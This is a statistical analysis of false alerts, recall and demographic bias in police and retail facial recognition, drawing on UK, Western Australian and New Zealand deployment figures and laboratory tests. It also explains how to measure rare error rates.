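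FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

Multiplying this by the number of people from group i who pass the camera gives the group's expected number of false alerts. That number will be higher if the watchlist contains many people who resemble the group's members, if the software is bad at telling those people apart, or if the cameras scan the group often.

NIST gives an example with a watchlist of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and women never match men. The FPIR is then about 20% for women (18% by the exact formula) and 0.8% for men. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men walk past, the system wrongly flags about 200 women and eight men. About 96% of the false alerts are therefore for women, who make up a fifth of the list.

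Differences of this size occur in real software. In its tests, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of women born in Eastern Europe falsely match someone on the list. At that setting, one algorithm falsely matched roughly 40% of women born in East Asia, a rate about 200 times higher. The test list contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

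A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. NIST suggests setting that threshold based on the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR).

#### The police database test

The National Physical Laboratory's test separated the quality of the software from the make-up of the watchlist. Its list contained about 30,000 images of each sex in each of three ethnic groups, so no group had more false matches merely because more of its members were on the list.

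| Person in the search image | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | Recall at 0.80 | Recall at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black or Asian person who was not on the watchlist was about a hundred times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. Nearly all the false matches for Black people were for women. Among Asian people, the false match rate was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the searches used only 401 people. Sixty of them were Black women, whose false match rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points.

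A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches for every group, but it made recall uneven, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Whether this gap matters less than the gap in false matches depends on the purpose of the search, because a miss benefits a suspect but harms a missing person.

When police search the database for an unknown suspect's face, a false match harms the person whose old custody photograph comes up, rather than the suspect, because that person may become part of an investigation. In effect, each search screens everyone in the database for one culprit. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million custody images in the database and around 25,000 searches a month.

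The laboratory also calculated how the results depend on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the top false candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match recent arrest figures, those shares changed to 9% and 29%. It concluded that the mix of people in the search images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but the bias remains, because Black women's share of the false candidates was still about nine times their 1% share of the arrests. The calculation also used a balanced list, unlike a real custody database.

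Another reason for caution is that the real database holds about a hundred times as many images as the test list. If the software follows the formula, its FPIR at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to about 19%. The laboratory tested only one list size, so its results don't show whether that happens. Blurred security camera images might also score lower than the clear photographs in the test and produce fewer false matches.

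According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

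That fall is much larger than the laboratory's recall figures would suggest, since even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered recall by only eight points in the test. Many of the lost leads may have been false matches. Real search images may also have been so poor that the higher threshold removed correct matches, as it did in the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues. It is impossible to tell how much useful information the forces gave up without knowing how many of the leads were correct.

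The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds a listed person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, recall reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the one in use is probably in the range where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office's main defence is that a trained user and an investigating officer must both check every potential match, and that police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

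Newer software may solve much of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. The government has chosen an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on that algorithm reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The benefit will depend on whether the police use those settings, as the events of 2024 show.

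### Matching on many attributes

Some systems look for people who match enough items from a long list of suspicious attributes, such as places visited, payments made or numbers called. As noted in the first section, these searches have no equivalent of the watchlist size N. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows that the number of attributes can affect false matches even more strongly than N does.

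Pollanen imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35. A false alert is far more likely than that, because matching any 15 of the 1,000 triggers an alert and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose them.

The calculation is easier if we count matches. An innocent person matches five attributes on average (1,000 × 0.005), and the number per person approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many rare events occur by chance. The probability of 15 or more matches is 0.0226%, so in a city of one million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

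The number of false alerts depends heavily on how many attributes the system monitors and how many matches it requires. If it monitors 2,000 attributes and still flags anyone who matches 15, the average number of matches rises to ten and the number of false alerts to about 83,000. Doubling a face watchlist would only have doubled the false alerts. If the system keeps 1,000 attributes but requires 20 matches, it would flag fewer than one innocent person per million. A modest change of threshold would therefore work in this example, although Pollanen argues that beyond a certain scale no such change can prevent failure. The higher threshold might also miss most of the real targets, but the model covers only innocent people, so recall can't be calculated from it.

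All these figures assume that an innocent person's matches are independent, meaning that matching one attribute doesn't make matching another more likely. Real attributes tend to come in groups. Someone who starts a job in a new district will visit several new places, use different shops and call different people. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 attributes form 200 groups of five, and a person always matches either all five in a group or none. The average is still five matches, but matching three groups is now enough to reach 15. The system would flag about 80,000 innocent people per million instead of 226, and raising the requirement to 20 matches would still leave about 19,000.

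## What live facial recognition trials have found

Most alerts in the early British trials of live facial recognition were wrong. Nearly all alerts in recent deployments in London and Western Australia have been correct, but a six-month pilot in London railway stations produced only one alert, which was false. Most of these figures are based on police officers' own judgement of whether each alert was correct.

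### Cardiff and Oxford Circus

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The figures usually cited are 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct, so 93% were wrong. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025), police data released later show 2,632 alerts, of which 2,554 (97%) were wrong and 78 were correct.

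The length of the watchlist is harder to establish. Press reports tend to give the size of the force's whole image database rather than the list the cameras searched that day. The Cardiff figures show how many alerts were wrong, but without the size of that list and a count of the faces scanned, they don't show how often the software confused two people.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned about 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in February 2020. Seven of the system's eight alerts were false. That is one false alert for every 1,230 faces, which is within the College of Policing's guideline of one in 1,000, but 88% of the alerts were false because the system found only one listed person. According to Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), every watchlist the Met had used by then held fewer than 10,000 images, so the software must have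 made at least one false match per 12 million comparisons.

### The 2023 laboratory test

Mansfield's study reports a test of newer NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory sent 405 volunteers through the crowds at five real deployments in July and August 2022, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. They walked past the cameras repeatedly, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each pass, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

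The volunteers were not on the police watchlists. The laboratory saved the video and later replayed it against its own lists, built around 178,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnic group. It added the volunteers' photographs to the list to measure recall, then removed them to measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), counting how often a volunteer matched a stranger. Each measurement used about 4,000 passes. The laboratory ignored alerts for other people in the crowd because it could not know who they were.

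| Threshold | Recall | FPIR with 178,000 images | Estimated FPIR with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, accepting poorer views of faces | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | below 0.004% |

The laboratory estimated the last column by scaling its measured results down in proportion to the size of the watchlist, using the approximation from the previous section. The software's default threshold is 0.60.

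The false match figures are based on very few events. At a threshold of 0.62 there were two false matches, both for the same person. At 0.60 there were ten, or twelve when the software accepted poorer views. In a parallel test with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and the laboratory could not find out why.

The recall figures are based on many more events, but they come from volunteers whom the laboratory told to walk through the cameras' zone and not to look down at their phones. Even so, at the default threshold, recall was 91% when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, it was 91% for people taller than 170 cm and 77% for shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them. With still photographs and no threshold, the same software ranked the right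 person first in every search.

At the loosest threshold, 33 volunteers had at least one false match. Of these, 22 were black, eight were Asian and three were white, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. At a threshold of 0.60, six volunteers had false matches, none of them white, and the laboratory judged that number too small to show a difference between groups. It recommended using 0.60 or higher.

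### London since 2024

The Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025. Its software raised 2,077 alerts, and officers judged ten of them (about 0.5%) false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from these deployments.

Parliament's science research office, POST, gives the threshold for that year as 0.6, which is difficult to reconcile with the laboratory's results. With a watchlist of about 18,000 images, the size the Met now uses, a threshold of 0.60 should have produced roughly 800 to 950 false alerts among three million faces. The Met was probably using a higher threshold.

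The Metropolitan Police's public register, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026, all at a threshold of 0.64. The watchlists held between 16,834 and 18,800 entries, except for one with 14,874. Its rows add up to 4,646,590 faces and 2,878 alerts, of which 17 (about 0.6%) were false.

That percentage may be slightly too low. Officers marked about 50 alerts as correct without confirming the person's identity, and another 13 alerts, in a few rows, are unclassified. Even if all of these were false, the false share would be under 3%, and some of the unclassified alerts led to arrests.

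In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture instead of a van. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports over 470,000 faces and one false alert between October 2025 and March 2026. The civil liberties group Statewatch objected in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the force had not released the full evaluation. For the last three months of the pilot, the register lists 12 deployments on North End, Croydon's main shopping street, with about 262,000 faces and one false alert. If these were the pilot's deployments, the register's figures for those three months are consistent with the Met's totals.

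Other English forces report similar results on a smaller scale. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and had 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows that the force used watchlists of about 2,900 people in Manchester city centre on two days in late 2025, and watchlists of about 9,000 there on three other days.

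| List | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,900 | 32,759 | 7 | 0 | 4,700 | 4 |
| About 9,000 | 96,984 | 40 | 0 | 2,400 | 10 |

The longer list had about three times as many names and produced alerts about twice as often. The added people may have been less likely to visit the city centre, though seven alerts are too few to be sure. A smaller share of its alerts led to an arrest, which suggests that the police wanted to check on many of the added people but not arrest them.

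### Western Australia

The Western Australian Police Force ran its trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. It scanned 1,380,882 faces and had 292 alerts, of which nine (3.1%) were false. That share was about six times as high as in London in 2024–25, but still very low.

The Western Australian Police Force describes its threshold as conservative but does not give its value, and its results omit the length of the watchlist. Officers stopped and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, who accounted for about half of the correct alerts. The trial also led to 122 arrests. Three deployments at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 across the whole trial. People on police lists were apparently much rarer among the fair's visitors.

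### The railway pilot

British Transport Police, who cover the railways, began piloting live facial recognition in London stations in February 2026. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group called the figures laughable.

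The second half of the pilot added no more alerts. After six months and 18 deployments, the system had scanned more than half a million faces, producing one false alert and no arrests, according to both Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, and Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. British Transport Police had already decided to continue, and announced in August, in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026), that the trial would run until November.

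Jaffer (2026) reports in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that British Transport Police attributed the lack of matches partly to "a deliberately high threshold". However, the force's *Frequently asked questions* gives the threshold as 0.64, the same as the Met's, and both forces use software from NEC.

People the police are looking for do pass through stations. The Met's 2026 register includes eight deployments at or near King's Cross, Paddington, Waterloo and London Bridge stations. They scanned about 120,000 people and raised 42 alerts, one of which was recorded as false. At that rate, scanning half a million faces would have produced about 170 correct alerts.

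The most likely explanation is the watchlist. Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, describes a list limited to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. British Transport Police's typical list has at most a few thousand entries, but its length alone may not explain the result. If each person on a list of 2,000 had been as likely to produce an alert as each person on the Met's list of 18,000, the pilot should still have found about 19 of them. The people on the list must have been less likely to pass the cameras, or the cameras must have missed them. During the deployments, officers arrested four people wanted by other forces without the software's help, which suggests that some wanted people passed through but were not on the list. A test with volunteers on the station concourse would show whether poor recall also contributed.

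### Supermarkets in New Zealand

Shops mostly use the technology to keep certain people out. In 2024 the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island tested it in 25 stores. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner reviewed the trial in 2025 and reported about 226 million face scans, 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches.

About 31% of alerts ended without a confirmed match, a much larger share than in London or Western Australia. Some of these alerts may have been correct, but staff could not confirm them. Even if all 534 were false, there was only one false alert per 420,000 scans, which makes the trial look more accurate than the police deployments. But the system counted the same shopper many times, so this rate is not comparable with the police figures.

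### Comparing the sites

The table shows how many faces the cameras scanned for each correct alert and for each false one, so a high figure means that kind of alert is rare.

| Deployment | Correct alerts | False alerts | Faces per correct alert | Faces per false alert | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 1 | 7 | 8,600 | 1,230 | 88% |
| Met, 2024–25 | 2,067 | 10 | 1,500 | 315,000 | 0.5% |
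| Met, January to October 2026 | 2,861 | 17 | 1,600 | 273,000 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 283 | 9 | 4,900 | 153,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | 0 | 1 | no correct alerts | over 500,000 | 100% |

(The correct alerts for 2026 in London include the unconfirmed and unclassified ones.)

The Met had about 207 correct alerts for each false one in 2024–25, and Western Australia had about 31 (the fifth column divided by the fourth). Western Australia's ratio was lower because its cameras flagged listed people about a third as often as London's and wrongly flagged other people about twice as often.

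The railway pilot's false positive rate, measured as false alerts per face scanned, was no higher than that of the other deployments, including London's. Its only alert was false, which is what Bayes' rule predicts when targets are extremely rare. However, 100% of alerts being false is weak evidence of what a longer pilot would find when there was only one alert.

The usual warning about mass screening does not hold in London because listed people are more common there, and false positives rarer, than the warning assumes. If the cameras catch 79% of listed people, as the laboratory's test suggests for a threshold of 0.64, then about one passing face in 1,300 belongs to someone on the list, compared with one in 10,000 in the earlier example. The false positive rate is also about 270 times lower than the 0.1% in that example. If the Met's rate had been 0.1%, the most the College of Policing's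 guideline allows, its 2026 deployments would have produced about 4,600 false alerts, and 62% of all alerts would have been wrong.

If people on the watchlist became about 170 times rarer in London's crowds, half of the alerts would be false, even with the same software.

### Why false alerts became rarer

The number of comparisons per false match is a fairer measure of the software because it accounts for the length of the watchlist. In London in 2026, the software compared 4,646,590 faces with an average list of about 18,000 images, which makes about 84 billion comparisons. It produced 17 false alerts, or one per 4.9 billion comparisons.

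| Source | Threshold | List size used | Comparisons per false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older NEC software, four deployments | not stated | 2,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 4 million |
| Laboratory test | 0.60 | 178,000 | 60 to 70 million |
| Laboratory test | 0.62 | 178,000 | about 360 million |
| Laboratory test | 0.64 | 178,000 | no false match in 712 million |
| Met, January to October 2026 | 0.64 | about 18,000 | 4.9 billion |

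The laboratory's clean result at 0.64 is consistent with London's rate, but the test was much too small to measure a rate that low.

Western Australia's false match rate per comparison depends on the size of its watchlist, which is unknown. The rate would be one per 770 million comparisons if the list had 5,000 images, and one per 3.1 billion if it had 20,000. It would match London's rate if the list had about 32,000 images.

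Better software accounts for part of the improvement, since moving the threshold alone cannot both reduce false matches and raise recall. Between the older version and the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.60, false matches per comparison fell roughly 20-fold and recall rose from 72% to 89%.

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 seems to have reduced false matches by a further factor of 70 to 80. This estimate is rough because it compares a laboratory test, in which the volunteers' identities were known, with Met records, which rely on officers' judgements. If all of London's unconfirmed and unclassified alerts had been false, the reduction would be only about 15- to 20-fold, still about the same as the reduction from the new software. In the laboratory test, the stricter threshold also lowered recall from 85% to 79%, so about one in five people on the watchlist walked past without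 an alert. The older software already missed 28%, so raising its threshold was less practical.

South Wales Police's record fits this account. Its false alerts fell from more than 2,500 at the 2017 final to none in 2022, and it now uses the newer NEC software at 0.64, as Biometric Update reports. The events and crowds also differed, so the fall does not measure the effect of the software alone.

Mansfield notes that poor watchlist images tended to cause more false alerts in past deployments. The laboratory left out about 2,000 pictures that the software rejected at its normal settings, including some taken in profile. Cameras can also cause misses. During the Cardiff test, the temperature reached 33 °C and the police cameras failed. With a hastily installed replacement, the system recognised far fewer volunteers until the laboratory adjusted the software to accept smaller faces and faces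 turned further from the camera.

The choice of site mainly affects the number of correct alerts. On 16 September 2026 the Met scanned 4,324 faces in Wood Green, in north London, and had 15 alerts, all correct. On 6 August it scanned 28,189 faces in Leicester Square, in the tourist district, and had one, also correct. Both deployments used the same threshold and a watchlist of about 18,000 people. Single-day results vary a lot by chance, but the rate of correct alerts differed almost a hundredfold. If every site had been like Leicester Square that day, about 9% of London's alerts would have been false, not 0.6%. A police force can therefore improve its published precision by choosing places where people on its watchlist are common.

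### What remains disputed

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were for black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for black people by chance about one time in 18. If only a quarter were, the figure would be about one in 2,400. A significant result would not by itself prove that the software is worse at telling black faces apart, since the make-up of the watchlist also matters.

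The choice of site is also part of this dispute. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that more than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with an above-average proportion of black residents. The Met says it chooses places with high crime. Scanning a group more often adds to its false alerts, whatever the reason for choosing the site.

Critics also question how useful correct alerts are. Big Brother Watch told the BBC that most people the Met flagged in 2024–25 were not wanted for arrest. The figures support this, as 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. In the 2026 register, just over half of alerts led to an arrest (about 1,500 of 2,878). Many of the others concern people under court orders. In one case publicised by the Met, an alert in Lewisham led officers to check the phone of a convicted stalker. A court had banned him from using a browser that hid his search history, and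 he went to prison after they found one. Other people who are correctly flagged have broken no condition, and the police stop them because of their record.

British watchlists also include children. Liberty Investigates' *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* describes concerns that their privacy needs more protection. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that no British law deals specifically with police facial recognition, while the number of faces police scan has risen from 4.7 million to 8.6 million in a year. At London's 2026 rate, scanning 8.6 million faces would produce about 31 false alerts.

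In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) won a court case over its policy, which the judges found compatible with human rights law. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* says that officers make a "bespoke, intelligence‑led watchlist" for each deployment. The register raises some doubt about how much the lists differ. On 6 January the list for Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 entries, and the one for Harrow, across the city, had 16,834. Most other pairs of lists from the same day are almost as close in length. Lists of the same length could contain different people, but the pattern looks more like one list for the whole of London with small daily changes. If so, the Met searches for nearly all the same people wherever it parks the van, including people with no known connection to the area.

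## How to measure error rates when both targets and errors are rare

The Metropolitan Police's 17 false alerts in 2026 made up 0.6% of its alerts and 0.0004% of the faces it scanned. Both figures are low, so it matters little which one people quote. The choice mattered a great deal in 2019, when newspapers reported that four in five people flagged in the force's early trials were innocent, while the force put its error rate at about one in 1,000.

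### The 42 alerts

The newspapers' figure came from Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They observed six deployments in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019, during which the software raised 46 alerts. They excluded three alerts that came before the officers on the street were ready to respond, and a repeat alert for someone officers had already stopped that afternoon.

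That left 42 matches. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. They checked the identity of the remaining 22 and found that 14 matches were wrong and eight were right.

These counts give several different error rates.

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 34 of 42 alerts did not end in a confirmed match | How often an alert failed to lead police to a listed person |
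| 64% | 14 of the 22 people checked were the wrong person | How often an identity check was a mistake |
| 38% | Officers rejected 16 of 42 alerts | How often officers disagreed with the software |
| About 0.1% | Wrong alerts divided by all faces scanned | A passer-by's chance of a wrong alert |

The first and last figures can both be true. If the cameras scanned 34,000 people and 34 of the 42 alerts were wrong, 81% of the alerts would be false and the false positive rate would be about 0.1%.

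The 38% figure follows an evaluation of the South Wales Police trials in treating the officer's opinion of the match as the truth. Here that means counting all 26 accepted alerts as correct, although 14 proved to be wrong.

Fussey and Murray wrote that eight alerts were verifiably correct, but they did not say that the other 34, or 81%, were wrong. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, nonetheless described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate". If every match that officers rejected was wrong, the true share of wrong alerts is between 71% and 81%, depending on how many of the four people whom officers lost were correctly matched. It could be lower, because officers can reject a correct match. In Soho, officers in the van were starting to conclude from an apparent age difference that one match was wrong, but a colleague had already stopped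 the person, who turned out to be the one on the list.

In *Facial recognition*, Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, objected to the force's measure, pointing out that not using the software at all would give an even lower error rate per face. Big Brother Watch (2023) made a similar point with an imaginary deployment that scans 100,000 people and raises 17 alerts, all of them wrong. Its error rate per face would be 0.017%, the same rate the Met was then quoting.

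Both objections show that the rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, but not whether the system is useful. The share of alerts that are false is not enough to judge usefulness either, since a system that raised an alert only for near-perfect matches could have no false alerts and still miss almost everyone on the list. Either figure must be combined with recall to judge whether a system is useful.

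The share of alerts that are false also depends on which deployments are added together. Big Brother Watch calculated that 85% of the Met's alerts between 2016 and May 2023 were false. Of the 150 false alerts in its table, 95 came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival weekend, before the force switched to a reportedly more accurate algorithm. For 2022 and 2023, the table lists 16 correct alerts and three false ones, so 16% were false. The table seems to count the repeat alert at Romford as false, although it was a correct match.

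Some police planners argued for longer watchlists, saying they would produce more matches. Fussey and Murray pointed out that dividing the number of matches by the length of the list gives a different result. Of the six deployments, the first day in Stratford had the highest ratio, with one alert for every 98 people on the list. Officers followed up four alerts that day, and all four were wrong.

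### How much chance affects a small count

The number of rare errors varies by chance even if the system doesn't change. The Met had ten false alerts in 2024–25, but in another year under the same conditions it might have had six or 15. A count of ten or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if the long-run average were 4.8 a year, and a count of ten or fewer would be equally unusual if the average were 18.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average is therefore roughly 5 to 18.

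The same calculation gives an interval for each of the recent deployments.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Interval for the expected number | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2024–25 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 171,000 to 656,000 |
| Met, January to October 2026 | 4,646,590 | 17 | 9.9 to 27.2 | 171,000 to 469,000 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 81,000 to 336,000 |
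| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 90,000 to 20 million |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 0 | up to 3 | at least 60,000 |

Western Australia's false positive rate was nearly twice London's, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. London's rates in its two periods are practically indistinguishable. *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion put to the elected London Assembly, cites 12 false alerts from over three million faces in 2025 and calls the technology "increasingly incredibly accurate". The technology has improved greatly since 2019, but counts of 10, 12 and 17 are too small to show whether it is still improving.

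Percentages can hide how small a count is. The local news site South East Londoner reported that the share of the Met's alerts that were false fell by 99.36% between 2020 and 2025, from 87.5% to 0.56%. The 87.5% was seven false alerts out of eight at Oxford Circus. With so few alerts, the true share could have been anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%, so the fall was certainly large but can't be given meaningfully to two decimal places.

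#### When there are no errors

Sussex's entry in the table uses a shortcut called the rule of three. If each of n trials has a chance p of producing an error, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without an error, any rate up to about 3/n is still plausible.

Biometric Update reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, none of them false. By the rule of three, up to 5% of its alerts could be false in the long run. If Sussex had the same false share as London in 2024–25, all 61 alerts would be correct about three times in four. With Western Australia's share of 3.1%, this would happen about one time in seven. The record is good, but it doesn't show that the Sussex system is better than the other two.

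#### Errors that come from the same person

These intervals assume that errors occur independently. But someone who resembles a person on the list may set off an alert every time they walk past. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight Apollo 4, a rival to the NEC software, three people caused all seven false alerts in 3,988 passes at a threshold of 55. The laboratory's standard error, which allows for these repeats, is 0.13 percentage points on a rate of 0.17%, about twice what seven independent errors would give.

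#### A threshold that looks perfect

The Met's early trials used a threshold of 0.55. Fussey and Murray give similarity scores for the alerts in Soho and Romford. In the two Soho deployments and the first one in Romford, all 17 wrong or unverified matches scored 0.59 or less, and four of the five correct matches scored above 0.60. On those three days, a threshold of 0.60 would apparently have removed all 17 and lost one correct match.

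However, a threshold chosen after seeing the scores will usually look better than it is, and five correct matches are too few to show how many real targets it would miss. A fair test would use some deployments to choose the threshold and others to measure the errors.

### Eight out of ten

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were for black people. The force said this imbalance was not statistically significant. Eight out of ten is compatible with a long-run share of between 44% and 97%, so the Met's statement is correct on a standard test only if black people made up at least about 44% of those who walked past the cameras.

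The Met's register does not record the ethnicity of passers-by. According to figures published by the London Assembly, 92 of 180 deployments in 2024 took place in areas with an above-average share of black residents. These figures are a poor substitute because many people on a shopping street live elsewhere, and some deployments scan far more people than others. In 2026 the Met scanned 55,970 faces on one day in Tottenham Court Road and 2,871 on another in Deptford.

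It would be better to pick about 1,000 passers-by at random, in proportion to the number of faces scanned at each site, and record their ethnicity. This would estimate the black share of the crowd to within about three percentage points. Unless observers stopped people to ask, they would have to judge ethnicity by eye, which would add some error. Separating the effect of the software from that of the watchlist would also require knowing the watchlist's make-up.

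A non-significant result also doesn't show that the software treats groups equally. Suppose a third of passers-by are black and the software wrongly flags them at twice the rate of everyone else. Half of the false alerts would then be for black people. With only ten false alerts, a standard test would detect the difference about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 65 false alerts, or roughly three years of deployments at the Met's 2026 rate. A laboratory test could reveal such a bias before the software is used on the street.

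### Measuring recall with volunteers

Police records don't show when someone on the watchlist walks past a camera without triggering an alert. The Met's cameras raised about 2,861 correct alerts in 2026, and its records would be the same whether the cameras had missed 300 people on the list or 3,000.

To measure recall, testers need to know, independently of the software, who walked past. In its early trials the Met put police officers, technical staff and other helpers on a second "blue" watchlist and tested the system on them as they walked past. It also held a trial in April 2019 with only volunteers on the list, but its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that the artificial setting limited the lessons for policing. The London Policing Ethics Panel, by contrast, thought the force could have measured basic error rates in a simulation with volunteers before trying the system on the public.

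The National Physical Laboratory's method of sending volunteers through a real crowd partly addresses both concerns. Staff log every pass, so a face that the software never detects still counts as a miss. The laboratory can also reuse the video. In 2026 it ran Corsight's software on footage from the 2022 deployments, so the software can be compared with NEC's on the same people in the same crowds. Corsight's software recognised volunteers on 89.3% of their passes at a threshold of 55, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

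#### How many volunteers?

If recall is r and every pass is independent, the number of passes needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus w is approximately

n = 3.84 × r(1 − r) / w²

But repeated walks by the same person are not independent, since a face that is hard for the software to recognise will tend to be hard every time. The laboratory's 3,988 passes gave about as much information on recall as 1,200 passes by different people would have. The next table gives estimates, based on these results, of how many volunteers a similar test would need if recall is about 89%.

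| Margin of error | Volunteers who each walk once | Volunteers who each walk ten times |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 37 | 13 |
| ±5 points | 147 | 50 |
| ±2 points | 918 | 312 |

Fifty people who each walk past ten times are therefore enough for a useful overall estimate. A tester would need about 300 people to get the same margin of error for each of six groups, such as men and women from three ethnic groups.

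A narrow interval can still be misleading if all the volunteers walk on the same day. On 7 July 2022 in Oxford Street, Corsight's recall was 84%, with an interval of about 80% to 88%. Three weeks later at Piccadilly Circus, it was 93%, which is outside that interval. Spreading the volunteers over several sites and days is probably more useful than adding walks at a single site.

The laboratory also took front-facing photographs of its volunteers in good light on the day they walked past the cameras. Police watchlists contain older, lower-quality pictures, so recall for wanted people is probably lower. Testers could measure the difference by putting old photographs of some volunteers on the list.

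#### Volunteers are less useful for false alerts

At the Met's 2026 rate of one false alert per 273,000 faces, volunteers would have to walk past the camera more than 800,000 times to produce three false alerts. The laboratory avoids this by using a list of 180,000 images and scaling the result down. Corsight produced seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, whereas the laboratory would have expected less than one with a list of 18,000. Scaling down works only for software whose false matches grow in proportion to the list.

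At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts in 3,988 passes. The laboratory puts the rate for a list of 18,000 at less than one in 20,000, but the rate could be higher than that. By the rule of three, the upper limit at 95% confidence is one in 1,330 on the long list and, if false alerts rise in proportion to list size, one in 13,300 on the shorter one.

### When nobody knows whether an alert was correct

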